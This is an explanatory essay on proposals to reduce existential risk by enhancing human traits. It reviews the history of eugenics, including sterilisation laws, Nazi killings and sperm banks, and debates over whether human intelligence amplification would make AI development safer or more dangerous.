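# Eugenics and population-level enhancement as a response to existential risk: the arguments, the evidence and the ethical objections

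## What is being proposed?

Some philosophers and researchers argue that humanity would manage existential risks better if people were more intelligent or more cooperative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. He holds that most of the danger over the next century comes from human activity, especially future technologies such as advanced biotechnology and machine intelligence. People have survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, but they have no comparable record of surviving their own inventions. If the danger is largely of human making, changing human judgement and conduct might reduce it.

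Existential risk covers more than extinction. Bostrom also includes a civilisation that stagnates permanently and one that reaches advanced technology but in an irreparably bad form. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that extinction should count only if it comes early, since the heat death of the universe will end humanity eventually. Bostrom defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originates on Earth, whatever its biology, and suggests that a permanent bar on transforming human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. However, Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, regard the loss of freedom as a degree of existential harm, so a compulsory enhancement programme could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

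### Why people's traits might matter

Writers differ about what people lack. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) argues that they lack ideas. It defends human intelligence amplification, which means any method of making living people more intelligent, or future people more intelligent than they would have been. Nobody yet knows how to solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or humanity intend, or how to persuade the world to do without the most powerful AI for a century. Tsvibt argues that both tasks need more brainpower than humanity now has.

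Others see the problem in how people treat one another. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups where everyone knew everyone else and tools affected only the immediate surroundings, so it is poorly suited to huge societies and weapons that could end life on Earth. Rakić and Ćirković attribute much of the difficulty of limiting climate change to poor coordination between the parties.

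Coordination fails most stubbornly in what economists call a collective action problem. In *Creating Future People*, a book in favour of genetic enhancement, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2024) describes this as a situation in which people pursuing their own goals produce a result that is bad for all of them. Suppose two executives run rival companies that are building powerful AI. Each would prefer both companies to slow down and test their systems rather than race. But neither can see what the other is doing, and a company that slows down alone loses the market without making anyone much safer, because its rival still releases a hastily built system. So both companies race, each fearing that the other will, and both executives get the outcome they wanted less.

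The remedy depends on what the executives would do if they no longer feared each other. If both would keep to a slowdown once they were sure the other would too, inspections that both trust would be enough. If either would use the other's restraint to pull ahead, the inspections would need to be backed by penalties, or the executives would need to want something besides winning. Smarter people might design better inspections, but they would not necessarily be less tempted to pull ahead, and raising the ability of a whole population would not obviously change the two executives.

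### The range of proposals

The remedies differ in their means and, more importantly, in who decides.

| Proposal | Who decides | How the trait changes | Trait usually sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| State control of reproduction | The government | Law, force or heavy pressure governs who has children | Intelligence, health, "character" |
| Incentives | Individuals, under rules that a funder sets | Payments or subsidies encourage some people to have children or donate sperm and eggs | Intelligence, health |
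| Voluntary embryo selection | Parents | Parents choose among embryos | Health, intelligence, personality |
| Moral bioenhancement | Individuals or the state, depending on the writer | Drugs, genetic selection or other biomedical means | Altruism, sense of justice |
| Non-genetic measures | Governments, schools and families | Nutrition, education, fewer toxins in pregnancy | Average cognitive ability |

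The categories overlap: parents who selected an embryo for its likely altruism would be practising moral bioenhancement by means of embryo selection.

Coercive eugenics, such as the compulsory sterilisation that several countries practised in the twentieth century, has almost no defenders in the current literature. Veit, Anomaly and colleagues (2021), in *Can 'eugenics' be defended?*, write that contemporary bioethicists unanimously reject Nazi-style programmes. Compulsion is still debated in work on moral bioenhancement, however. According to Rakić and Ćirković, Persson and Savulescu favoured compulsory moral enhancement in 2008 and have since neither advocated nor opposed it. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that such enhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public.

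Incentives fall between compulsion and free choice, and the line is not always clear. Paying donors with a particular genetic profile leaves everyone else free to reproduce as before, but a benefit that a poor family cannot afford to refuse is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) describes cases in which judges or states offered long-term contraception as a condition of probation or continued welfare payments.

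Voluntary embryo selection falls under liberal eugenics, the view that parents may choose their children's genetic traits while the state stays neutral about which traits are best. Anomaly discusses two principles that might guide such parents. Under procreative beneficence, they should choose the child with the best chance of the best life, and under procreative altruism, the child who will contribute most to the welfare of others. Arguments from existential risk depend on either the altruistic principle or a coincidence between what parents want for their own children and what the world needs. Anomaly warns that the two can differ. For example, if every couple selects for taller sons and height carries health risks, after a few generations the population will have those risks without anyone having gained an advantage.

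The most familiar proposals are non-genetic. Slate, in an essay on enhancement and human survival, counts education as a cognitive enhancement because learning to read permanently changes how the brain processes language. Veit and colleagues see a close moral analogy between choosing an embryo at lower risk of cognitive disability and public-health advice that pregnant women avoid mercury and heavy drinking, both of which can damage a child's brain. But selecting an embryo determines which child exists, while reducing mercury exposure improves the prospects of a child who will exist either way.

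### What counts as eugenics

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's inherited traits by influencing who reproduces or which embryos are carried to term. The British scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. His followers distinguished positive eugenics, which encourages people with favoured traits to have children, from negative eugenics, which discourages or prevents others from doing so.

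Writers dispute whether voluntary choice by parents counts as eugenics. Veit and colleagues define eugenics broadly, as any strategy or decision meant to improve the genetic heritage of a child, a community or humanity, and conclude that everyone who considers prenatal testing justifiable is a eugenicist. Robert Wilson (2021), in *Eugenics offended*, calls this false, because a woman may want a prenatal test for her own health or to plan her family, without aiming to improve anyone. Wilson reserves the word for ideas, practices, policies and laws that aim to improve human beings across generations by shifting the balance of desirable and undesirable traits in a population. His definition also covers measures that involve no genetic technology, such as immigration restrictions and bans on interracial marriage. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Eugenic Thinking and the Cognitive Sciences*, Wilson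 (2024) emphasizes the sorting of people into kinds according to the traits they seem likely to pass on.

Wilson has the stronger argument about ordinary prenatal testing, because the motives he lists are common and have nothing to do with the population. But anyone who recommends embryo selection as a defence against extinction does want to change the traits of future generations. Their proposal is eugenics under both definitions, including Wilson's narrower one, even if no parent is pressured. Calling it eugenics does not settle whether it is wrong.

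### Heritability and embryo selection

Genetic proposals depend on heritability, which is the share of a trait's variation in a given population and environment that is associated with genetic differences. It does not measure how "genetic" the trait is in any one person. Anomaly uses height to show that heritability depends on the environment. Where some people eat well and others go hungry, diet explains part of the variation in height, so heritability may be lower than if everyone ate equally well. He puts the heritability of intelligence in adults at 60 to 80 percent and that of the main personality traits at about 50 percent.

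Figures like these indicate that there is genetic variation for selection to act on, but they do not rule out large environmental effects. If everyone in a population began to eat better, average height could rise substantially while heritability stayed the same or even increased.

Embryo selection also requires a way to predict traits from DNA. Researchers measure a trait in a large number of people, compare their genomes, and estimate the small effect associated with each of many variants. Adding up the estimated effects in one genome gives a polygenic score. Doctors create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test the DNA of each and calculate its scores. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. They can choose only among the genetic combinations in those embryos, and a round of IVF yields few of them.

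A score gives a probability, and its accuracy depends on the trait and on how closely the parents' ancestry matches that of the people in the original research. Anomaly argues that a score can be checked on adult siblings, without waiting for the embryos to grow up. Adult siblings are related to one another just as one couple's embryos are, so a valid score should also predict which sibling has more of the trait.

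### Three different targets

Advocates often move without notice between raising a population's average ability, producing more people of exceptional ability, and strengthening cooperative motives.

Small changes in an average can matter. Slate reports a calculation by Bostrom that a 1 percent gain in cognitive performance, too small to notice in one person, would speed up research about as much as 100,000 extra scientists if it reached all of the world's 10 million scientists. Raising the average also increases the proportion of people with very high scores. If test scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a three-point gain for everyone would nearly double the proportion above 145, from about 13 people in 10,000 to about 26.

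Adding a small number of exceptionally able people barely changes a population's average. A thousand people who each scored 60 points above the mean would raise the average of a country of 100 million by less than a thousandth of a point. They might still matter greatly to a research field that employs only a few thousand. This is closer to what tsvibt means by "millions of geniuses" who cure diseases and so weaken the motive for building dangerous AI. That goal requires very large gains in a moderate number of people, and the whole population need not take part. Making voters and officials more trustworthy would require wide participation, though smaller gains per person could be enough.

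Cooperative motives are a separate target, since people can behave cooperatively without them. Anomaly, drawing on the economist Garett Jones, says that intelligent people tend to cooperate more in large part because they are patient, and that they do not have better moral motives. Persson and Savulescu want to change people's motives, above all altruism and the sense of justice. Their critic John Harris replies in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral enhancement must consist in large part of cognitive enhancement, which would make intelligence and moral motives overlapping targets. If Harris is wrong, a programme could raise intelligence without making the executives in the AI race any less ready to exploit each other.

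### What the argument needs

Any argument for changing people's traits in order to reduce existential risk rests on five claims:

1. The proposed means can change the trait.
2. The change makes people better at cooperating or at solving problems.
3. Better cooperation or problem-solving lowers the risk.
4. The benefit comes in time.
5. The means are permissible.

If any one of these claims is false, a given proposal fails, however good the evidence for the rest. Moderate doubts also compound, so someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument only about a one-in-three chance.

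In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom recommends enhancing human cognition before machines surpass it. He accepts that smarter people would advance computer science faster, so machines would surpass us sooner, but he thinks this is worthwhile because more competent people would oversee the transition. Someone who disagrees could accept that enhancement improves problem-solving but deny that it lowers the risk.

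Timing is most difficult for proposals that work through new births, since an embryo chosen today will not be an adult researcher for two decades or more. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expect embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom tsvibt cites in support of amplification, recommends it on the assumption that the world has already delayed the most dangerous AI for a while. In *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu doubt that moral education and social reform alone can change people's motives fast enough. But their own remedy, moral bioenhancement, would also have to work in time, and Rakić and Ćirković, who share their interest in it, cannot say when its goals will become achievable.

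Proposals that might have similar effects can differ in whether they are permissible. An objection to compulsory sterilisation does not apply to school meals, and it applies to voluntary embryo selection only with a further argument about pressure on parents, inequality or the treatment of disabled people. A proposal that fails as a defence against extinction may still be justified on other grounds. For example, a couple can choose an embryo because it has a lower risk of diabetes, whatever they think about AI.

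## What happened when selective breeding of people was tried?

Francis Galton hoped that selective breeding would make nations better governed as well as healthier. In *Eugenics: Its Definition, Scope and Aims*, a paper he read to London's Sociological Society in 1904, he asked his audience to imagine the average person rising to the level of the better half of the population. He thought such a nation would be "politically more provident" and fitter for its "vast imperial opportunities". He also expected its demagogues to face a more sensible public and men of very rare ability to become more common.

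His confidence went back to 1869, when he published a study of several hundred eminent Englishmen and concluded that people inherit their abilities. In *The quest to breed gifted children*, Anna Faherty objects that he assumed gifted people always succeed, although women and the poor had few of the opportunities he had enjoyed.

In his 1904 paper, Galton proposed that scholars collect records of thriving families and teach the public about heredity. He did not call for force, and he expected social disapproval to prevent most unsuitable marriages. He warned that hasty action would raise false hopes and discredit the science. He also left morals out of the discussion as far as possible, because people could not agree on what makes a character good.

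### Muller's plan for intelligence and cooperation

The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who discovered that X-rays cause mutations, thought selective breeding had to take account of character. In *Out of the Night*, Muller (1935) foresaw a long age in which humanity would reshape its own nature by its "ever growing intelligence and cooperation". According to Faherty, he wanted breeding decisions to favour both high intelligence and "comradeliness". He envisaged thousands of women conceiving with semen from a single exceptional man, and his examples of such men included Isaac Newton and Karl Marx.

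Muller sympathised with communism and moved to the Soviet Union in 1933. Three years later he wrote to Stalin urging a programme of artificial insemination, according to *The politics of human heredity in the USSR, 1920–1940*. Krementsov (2018), in *Resonance*, writes that organised Soviet eugenics had already disappeared by the end of 1930, as Marxist critics came to condemn any biological account of humanity's future. According to Indiana University's *Hermann J. Muller*, Muller heard early in 1937 that Stalin had read his book and rejected it, and a colleague urged him to leave the country. His programme, the most ambitious plan to breed for both intelligence and cooperation, never began.

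In 1939 Muller and other geneticists, including J. B. S. Haldane and Julian Huxley, published a statement in *Nature* that became known as the Geneticists' Manifesto. They named three things worth improving: health, intelligence, and a temperament that favours fellow-feeling over personal success. But they argued that roughly equal opportunity had to come first, partly because nobody could compare people's inherited worth while some children grew up in privilege and others in poverty. Children's later achievements are poor evidence of their genes when their homes are very unequal. They also called for an end to race prejudice, economic security for parents, and effective birth control.

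After the war Muller turned to frozen sperm and argued for it in terms close to those of existential risk. Time's *Frozen Fatherhood* reports a speech in which he said that modern medicine let people with less intelligence and fewer genes for mutual aid survive and have children. He said humanity could not survive in the long run if it treated every life as equally sacred. Yet he opposed dictation by politicians, doctors or geneticists, which he expected to be self-defeating.

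The geneticist Joshua Lederberg described Muller's final plan in *A Test Tube Daddy* (The Washington Post, 1967), shortly after Muller's death. Muller had come to rank cooperativeness first and intelligence second among the traits to select. An idealistic group would choose outstanding men and freeze their sperm, but would not use it widely until decades after each donor's death, so that the choice would rest on lasting reputation rather than passing fame. Couples with an infertile husband would be the first to use it. Lederberg thought the genetics of personality was far too little understood to justify the scheme, and he suspected that a society able to run it well might already be wise enough not to need it. However, he doubted that it could do worse than ordinary mating.

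Lederberg's last point is a serious problem for proposals to correct poor collective judgement through a public breeding programme, since the programme would depend on that same judgement. It is a weaker objection to choices that parents can make without an institution to manage them.

### Sterilisation by law

American states began passing sterilisation laws long before the geneticists wrote their manifesto. Indiana passed the first in 1907. Virginia passed one in 1924, and officials there tested it in court with the case of Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old in a state institution.

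In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld an order to sterilise Carrie Buck. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, described Buck, her mother and her child, who was born outside marriage, as "feeble minded". He reasoned that the state sometimes asks its best citizens to give their lives for the public welfare, so it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "sap the strength of the State". He thought the principle that justified compulsory vaccination also justified sterilisation, and wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented.

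Thirty-one states eventually ran sterilisation programmes, many using the wording of Virginia's law, according to the introduction to the ruling on the educational site Teaching American History. Doctors sterilised almost 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California. North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977.

Sweden passed sterilisation laws in 1934 and 1941, while its governments were building a welfare state. Doctors carried out about 63,000 sterilisations before the law changed in the mid-1970s, the great majority on women. Some women wanted the operation, while others signed a consent form because officials had made it a condition of an abortion or of release from an institution. The total therefore does not show how many people the state forced.

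Germany moved faster and on a far larger scale. In July 1933, less than six months after Hitler took office, his government made sterilisation compulsory for people with certain supposedly hereditary conditions, including schizophrenia, epilepsy, deafness and "congenital feeble-mindedness". Special courts of one judge and two doctors decided the cases, and surgeons sterilised about 400,000 people. In 1939 officials began to kill disabled children, and then adult patients. They had gassed about 70,000 patients by August 1941, and medical staff then went on killing by starvation and drugs. Some of the men who had run the gas chambers later helped to run the camps in occupied Poland where the Nazis murdered Jews.

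Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026), in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, conclude that Germany's eugenic measures, which geneticists supported, eventually opened the path to genocide. Hitler had cited American laws as a precedent. The United States and Sweden each sterilised tens of thousands of people but did not go on to commit mass murder. Britain never passed a sterilisation law. In July 1931 Parliament rejected a bill to legalise voluntary sterilisation of "mental defectives" by 167 votes to 89.

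### How officials diagnosed unfitness

Aylward and colleagues point out that eugenicists treated "feeble-mindedness", a social category, as a genetic one. Officials applied the label to people who did badly on tests, were poor, broke the law or had children outside marriage. Carrie Buck said she became pregnant after a relative of her foster parents raped her. Witnesses judged her daughter abnormal as a baby, but the girl later made the honour roll at her school. In later decades North Carolina sterilised a disproportionate number of Black women, and California a disproportionate number of people of Mexican descent.

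Much of the supposed science came from the American psychologist Henry Goddard. He published family trees that appeared to show feeble-mindedness as a recessive trait, one that appears only in people who inherit the gene variant from both parents. In 1917 the Harvard geneticist Edward East repeated the claim and estimated that three people in a thousand were feeble-minded. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett used that figure to calculate what sterilisation could achieve. Later scholars found bias, embellishment and fabrication in Goddard's work.

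The calculation starts from the frequency of the harmful variant, *q*. If people mate at random, a share *q*² of them inherit two copies and show the trait. When *q*² is three in a thousand, *q* is about 5.5 percent. Roughly one person in ten then carries a single copy without showing the trait, and these carriers hold almost 95 percent of the harmful copies. If nobody with the trait has children, *q* falls only to *q*/(1 + *q*), or about 5.2 percent, in the next generation, and the number of people with the trait falls by about a tenth. The decline slows with every generation after that. Punnett calculated that reducing the trait to one person in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years.

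Punnett, a committed eugenicist, still supported the project and proposed finding the carriers and restricting their reproduction too. By his own figures, that would have extended the policy from three people in a thousand to about one in ten.

The statistician R. A. Fisher replied in 1924 that sterilisation could reduce feeble-mindedness by 17.4 percent in one generation and by over 40 percent in three. The formula above gives exactly those results if one person in a hundred has the trait at the start. The Eugenics Society, which was campaigning for the sterilisation bill, printed and distributed thousands of copies of his paper. Both men calculated correctly but wrongly assumed that a single gene caused feeble-mindedness.

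The physician Lionel Penrose surveyed patients at an institution in Colchester and reported in 1938 that mental disability had many different causes, some genetic and some environmental. He later pointed out that brothers and sisters resemble each other partly because they share a home, and concluded that a slight improvement in living conditions in one generation could easily outweigh any genetic effect of differences in birth rates. Later research attributes a larger part of ordinary differences in intelligence to genes than Penrose did, but it also traces those differences to a very large number of genetic variants spread through the whole population. Sterilising people with a particular diagnosis would therefore leave nearly all of these variants in place.

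Neither American nor Swedish officials demonstrated a change in their population's inherited traits. The United States sterilised less than one in a thousand of its population, too few to change a national average noticeably. In Germany, the psychiatrist E. Fuller Torrey and his colleague Robert Yolken estimated in 2010, the Nazis sterilised or killed at least 73 percent of people with schizophrenia. After the war, fewer Germans were living with the disorder, but the rate of new cases was unexpectedly high. War and changing diagnostic habits complicate the comparison, but it gives no sign that the programme reduced schizophrenia in the next generation. Most people with schizophrenia have parents who do not have it.

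### Incentives and a sperm bank

Singapore tried incentives after its prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, complained in 1983 that women with degrees were having too few children and less educated women too many. In 1984 the government gave the children of graduate mothers who had at least three children priority in primary school admission. It also offered S$10,000 to poor, less educated mothers under thirty who agreed to sterilisation after their first or second child. The priority rule angered many voters, including graduates, and the ruling party's share of the vote fell sharply at the election that December. The government withdrew the rule in 1985, too soon for it to have had any detectable effect on inherited ability.

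A private sperm bank in Escondido, California, came closest to carrying out Muller's plan. Robert Graham, who had made a fortune from shatterproof plastic lenses, named it the Hermann J. Muller Repository for Germinal Choice. It operated from 1979 to 1999, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Graham gave the sperm free to married couples and hoped very intelligent women would apply. The press called it the Nobel Prize sperm bank, but Faherty reports that only three laureates donated and none of their donations produced a child. Most donors were successful scientists, mathematicians or engineers.

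Graham selected donors for intelligence, as Muller had wanted, but never applied Muller's requirement that they also show some altruism. When Muller's widow learned that one donor was William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor who claimed that Black people were genetically inferior, she asked Graham to take her husband's name off the project. The precedent is discouraging for anyone who hopes that voluntary selection will produce more cooperative people, because Graham put the plan into practice without selecting for cooperativeness.

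More than 200 children were born through the bank, according to Washington Monthly's *Who's Your Daddy* (2005), a review of the journalist David Plotz's history of it. About 75 million children were born in the United States over the same twenty years, so the bank accounted for fewer than three births in a million. Graham planned to study the children but never did. Even in a careful study, it would have been hard to separate the effect of the donors' genes from the influence of parents who wanted a gifted child enough to seek out such a donor.

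### Which failures depended on coercion

The scientific errors did not depend on coercion. Eugenicists mistook the effects of poverty for heredity, looked for single genes where there were none, and trusted family trees that they should have checked. People who choose freely can make the same mistakes, and Graham's customers took a similar gamble when they assumed that a donor's career was a good guide to his genes. Leading scientists made these errors too, including Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics. Some scientists objected. In *Heredity and Politics*, Haldane (1938) warned that a premature use of "rather scanty knowledge" would achieve little and discredit genetics. But in 1934, when Haldane was its president, Britain's Genetical Society voted ten to five against letting its committee speak publicly about heredity, which one member had wanted as an answer to Nazi claims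 about Jews.

Coercion made such errors much more harmful. A couple who overestimate a sperm donor still have a child they wanted, whereas a surgeon who sterilises a healthy woman on a false diagnosis may leave her permanently unable to have children.

The abuses of power depended on coercion, or on pressure close to it. The superintendent who held Carrie Buck also petitioned for her sterilisation. Virginia's law gave her notice, a hearing and a right of appeal, and Holmes was satisfied that officials had followed every step. These safeguards did not protect her, because the officials and judges who heard her case accepted the same false category. When her lawyer objected that the law applied only to people in institutions, Holmes dismissed this as the "usual last resort" of constitutional arguments. Voluntary schemes remove this danger only if people can refuse without serious loss, which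 is doubtful when the state offers a poor mother S$10,000.

Eugenics would still have other faults even if geneticists could predict every trait perfectly and nobody were forced. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* argues that coercion was never the moral core of eugenics, since most eugenicists did not set out to coerce anyone. Galton's paper fits that description. Someone would still have to decide which traits to favour, and perfect genetics would not settle that. Muller and Graham proposed much the same technique for nearly opposite political ends. Muller wanted to breed people for a more cooperative, socialist society. According to San Diego Reader's *Where'd You Get Those Genes*, Graham believed that revolutions such as the Russian one happened when "inferior stock" outnumbered and overwhelmed the ruling classes. Penrose denied that any group of experts could identify the desirable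 traits, because a trait that is harmful in one environment can be useful in another.

Selection can also entrench inequality even when no one is forced to take part. Haldane complained in 1924 that many members of the Eugenics Education Society wanted tax relief for parents but opposed help for poor children paid for by the rich. Children whose parents choose them for a purpose may also feel bound to fulfil it. Doron Blake, the best known of the children from Graham's bank, said at eighteen that he felt pressure from other people's expectations and did not want "to be special".

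## Would more intelligent people make AI safer or more dangerous?

The most detailed recent argument for raising human intelligence concerns the danger from AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who writes online as tsvibt, has argued both sides. He defended human intelligence amplification (HIA) in 2025, then wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which lists all the reasons he could think of that it might make matters worse. He works on HIA himself and expects to continue.

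Both essays are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything the human mind can, and about large gains in human intelligence. A gain of 30 or 50 IQ points would be enough to turn an average person into a genius. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen aims for many people seven standard deviations above the average. That is an IQ of 205, which would occur by chance in about one person in a trillion.

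### The case for amplification

Benson-Tilsen's main claim is that it takes more ideas to produce good outcomes than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. He thinks it is likewise much easier to build an AI that does great damage than one that benefits humanity. If he is right, greater intelligence should help people who want a safe AI more than people who merely want a powerful one.

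Engineers usually use trial and error to make up for gaps in their understanding. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this can work for AGI, since the first failure might kill everyone. Researchers would have to get the design right through foresight. Experiments might still give them some practice. Reed describes a research group, Resolution, which holds that tests on leading AI models can approach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, only from below. The group plans to add mathematical models and small experiments that imitate the problems expected above human level. If these work, researchers will depend less on foresight.

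Benson-Tilsen also expects the abundance created by millions of geniuses to weaken the motive for building AGI. AGI developers would then find it harder to justify their work to the public, and a richer society could spend more on monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties. This argument applies best to people who want AGI for its benefits to everyone. Abundance would do less to restrain a company that fears its rival, because the two would still be competing even if other people cured many diseases. The geniuses would also have to make their discoveries before AI systems made similar ones.

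Benson-Tilsen's remaining argument is that more capable AI researchers would recognise the danger. Someone with a good feel for exponential growth can tell immediately from the first thousand cases in a pandemic how soon to be afraid, and he expects a sufficiently capable researcher to see the risk from AGI just as vividly. He also argues that if many people who were plainly more capable than today's developers refused to build AGI, the developers would find it harder to keep up their morale. He concedes that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but he thinks this is harder when a danger seems concrete and near.

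The behaviour of intelligent people today gives this last argument little support. A reader who commented on the second essay estimated that millions of living people have IQs above 145, and observed that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Ten years ago they might never have thought about AI, but that is no longer a plausible explanation. The reader concluded that intelligence adds surprisingly little to strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. Another explanation is that most people, whatever their ability, work on what their careers reward. Some of these millions may also have considered the danger and judged it small. However, career rewards would influence enhanced people too, and they might also judge the danger small.

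### Yudkowsky's proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends amplification only if AI development stops first. He and Nate Soares explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that humans are nowhere close to solving alignment and are bad at telling whether they have solved it. They compare the situation to that of alchemists, who could not distinguish a feeling of insight from the knowledge needed to turn lead into gold.

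Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps beyond" Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they do not. Their example of foresight is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone saw a satellite's clock drift. They would rather entrust alignment to enhanced people than to AI because humans come "pre-aligned", with much the same social motives. They think that an AI able to solve alignment would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its solution was safe.

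Another page on the site, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that smarter people might reduce the risk by designing better treaties, professional rules and social norms, even if they failed to solve alignment.

Yudkowsky had already argued in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a 2023 article for Time, that "the moratorium on new large training runs needs to be indefinite and worldwide". He was willing to consider an exception for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, but would drop the exception if it complicated the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares write that amplification is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They think a large number of enhanced researchers might solve alignment if they had years or decades, but could not under the pressure of an arms race. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with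 AI?* compares enhanced humans competing with superintelligence to cyborg horses, built with the technology of 1908, competing with the Model T.

The two proposals also differ over who would be enhanced. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a "crack team" whose members are visibly altruistic from the start, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in an institution with well-designed incentives. They accept that people may reasonably fear a grab for power. Benson-Tilsen assumes that amplification would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it would be largely unworkable and hard to justify. He argues that wide access would strengthen the majority who want dangerous research regulated, whereas a privileged minority might escape regulation. But if everyone has access, nobody can ensure that enhanced people work on alignment.

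### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen also makes an argument that does not rely on a detailed forecast about AI. He says that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one for avoiding catastrophe, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. He acknowledges that this is not really a proof.

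The idea comes from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), which offers a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In one study it cites, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with unreliable service, 58 percent preferred to keep it, and only 6 percent chose the more reliable and more expensive service that other customers had. Among customers with the more reliable service, 60 percent preferred to keep it, and only 6 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable one.

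The test works for any trait or quantity that comes in degrees. If someone believes that raising average intelligence would have bad consequences overall, Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would have good ones. Anyone who answers no is claiming that society is at a local optimum, a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a scale are local optima, so the person needs a reason for thinking that society is at one. If they can't give a good reason, it is fair to suspect status quo bias.

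Bostrom and Ord consider four possible reasons not to raise intelligence: evolution may already have found the best level, the transition may cost too much, the change may be too risky, or there may be no moral reason to create people whose lives would go better. They reject all four. They reply, for example, that society would bear the transition costs only once, while the benefits would be permanent.

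Bostrom and Ord strengthen the argument with a thought experiment. A chemical that mildly damages the brain gets into the water supply, and everyone takes a permanent gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would want to add more of the chemical to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord infer that it would also be good to use the therapy if the water had never been contaminated.

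The reasoning is less secure when applied to AI. Someone could refuse to poison the water because brain damage is bad for people in many ways, and still believe that a less able population would take longer to build AGI. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), which suggested that slower growth was good news because it left more time for research on safety ("FAI" means "friendly AI"). A participant in the discussion asked whether "dumber politicians" would improve the odds too. A person who thinks lower intelligence would reduce this risk is not claiming that the present level is optimal, so the test does not show bias.

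Benson-Tilsen suggests another objection to his own argument, which is that institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a fast change could disrupt whatever ability they have to regulate dangerous technology. Bostrom and Ord's answer to such transition costs, that they are temporary while the benefits last, fails here because extinction during the transition would be permanent.

Bostrom and Ord add in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Benson-Tilsen wants very large changes. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they believed. Under the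 test, opponents of amplification must still explain why more intelligence would be harmful, and Benson-Tilsen's second essay contains several possible explanations.

### The case against amplification

Benson-Tilsen divides capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful, into two rough types, which he calls Red and Blue. Red research scales up proven ideas in huge training runs. Blue research is exploratory and depends more on difficult new ideas than on money, so extra intelligence would speed it up directly. It may also appeal to very clever people, because it is technical, ambitious and possible to do alone. Governments would struggle to regulate it, since it needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation.

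Red research needs large data centres, which governments can detect, but its money and status attract talented people. Benson-Tilsen points out that people have continued to join it despite many public warnings about the risk. Children born with enhanced intelligence would grow up with similar warnings and salaries, so they might join it too.

In his account, talented newcomers find it harder to contribute to alignment research than to capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments in parallel, see what works, and combine one group's training method with another's data. Alignment researchers cannot yet study the most important problems directly, because most of these will appear only in real AGI. They often make progress by learning why an approach cannot work, so newcomers must understand the known obstacles before they can contribute. The work also requires patience,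 humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ tests measure poorly. Yudkowsky worried about economic growth for a similar reason. As *Economic growth and parallelization of work* summarises it, safety research depends more on insights that build on one another, while AI research in general is easier to divide among many people and gains more from computing power.

Benson-Tilsen infers that alignment benefits most from a few extremely intelligent people, whereas capabilities research can also use many people who are somewhat more intelligent than average. This is a serious problem for proposals to raise a whole population's intelligence. If everyone gained a few IQ points, there would be many more people able to work as programmers, but hardly any more people seven standard deviations above average, whom he thinks alignment requires.

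Regulation might not keep up either. Someone has to explain the danger to politicians and the public, who then need time to absorb it and agree on a response. New ideas do little to shorten this process, and most of the people involved are already alive and would not be enhanced. Benson-Tilsen fears a threshold effect, in which control may fail fairly suddenly if researchers become faster and regulators do not, much as governments lose control of tax evasion or pirated films. Conflict over enhancement could also distract countries from AI, and a government that saw a rival enhancing its people might rush to build AGI before the enhanced children grew up.

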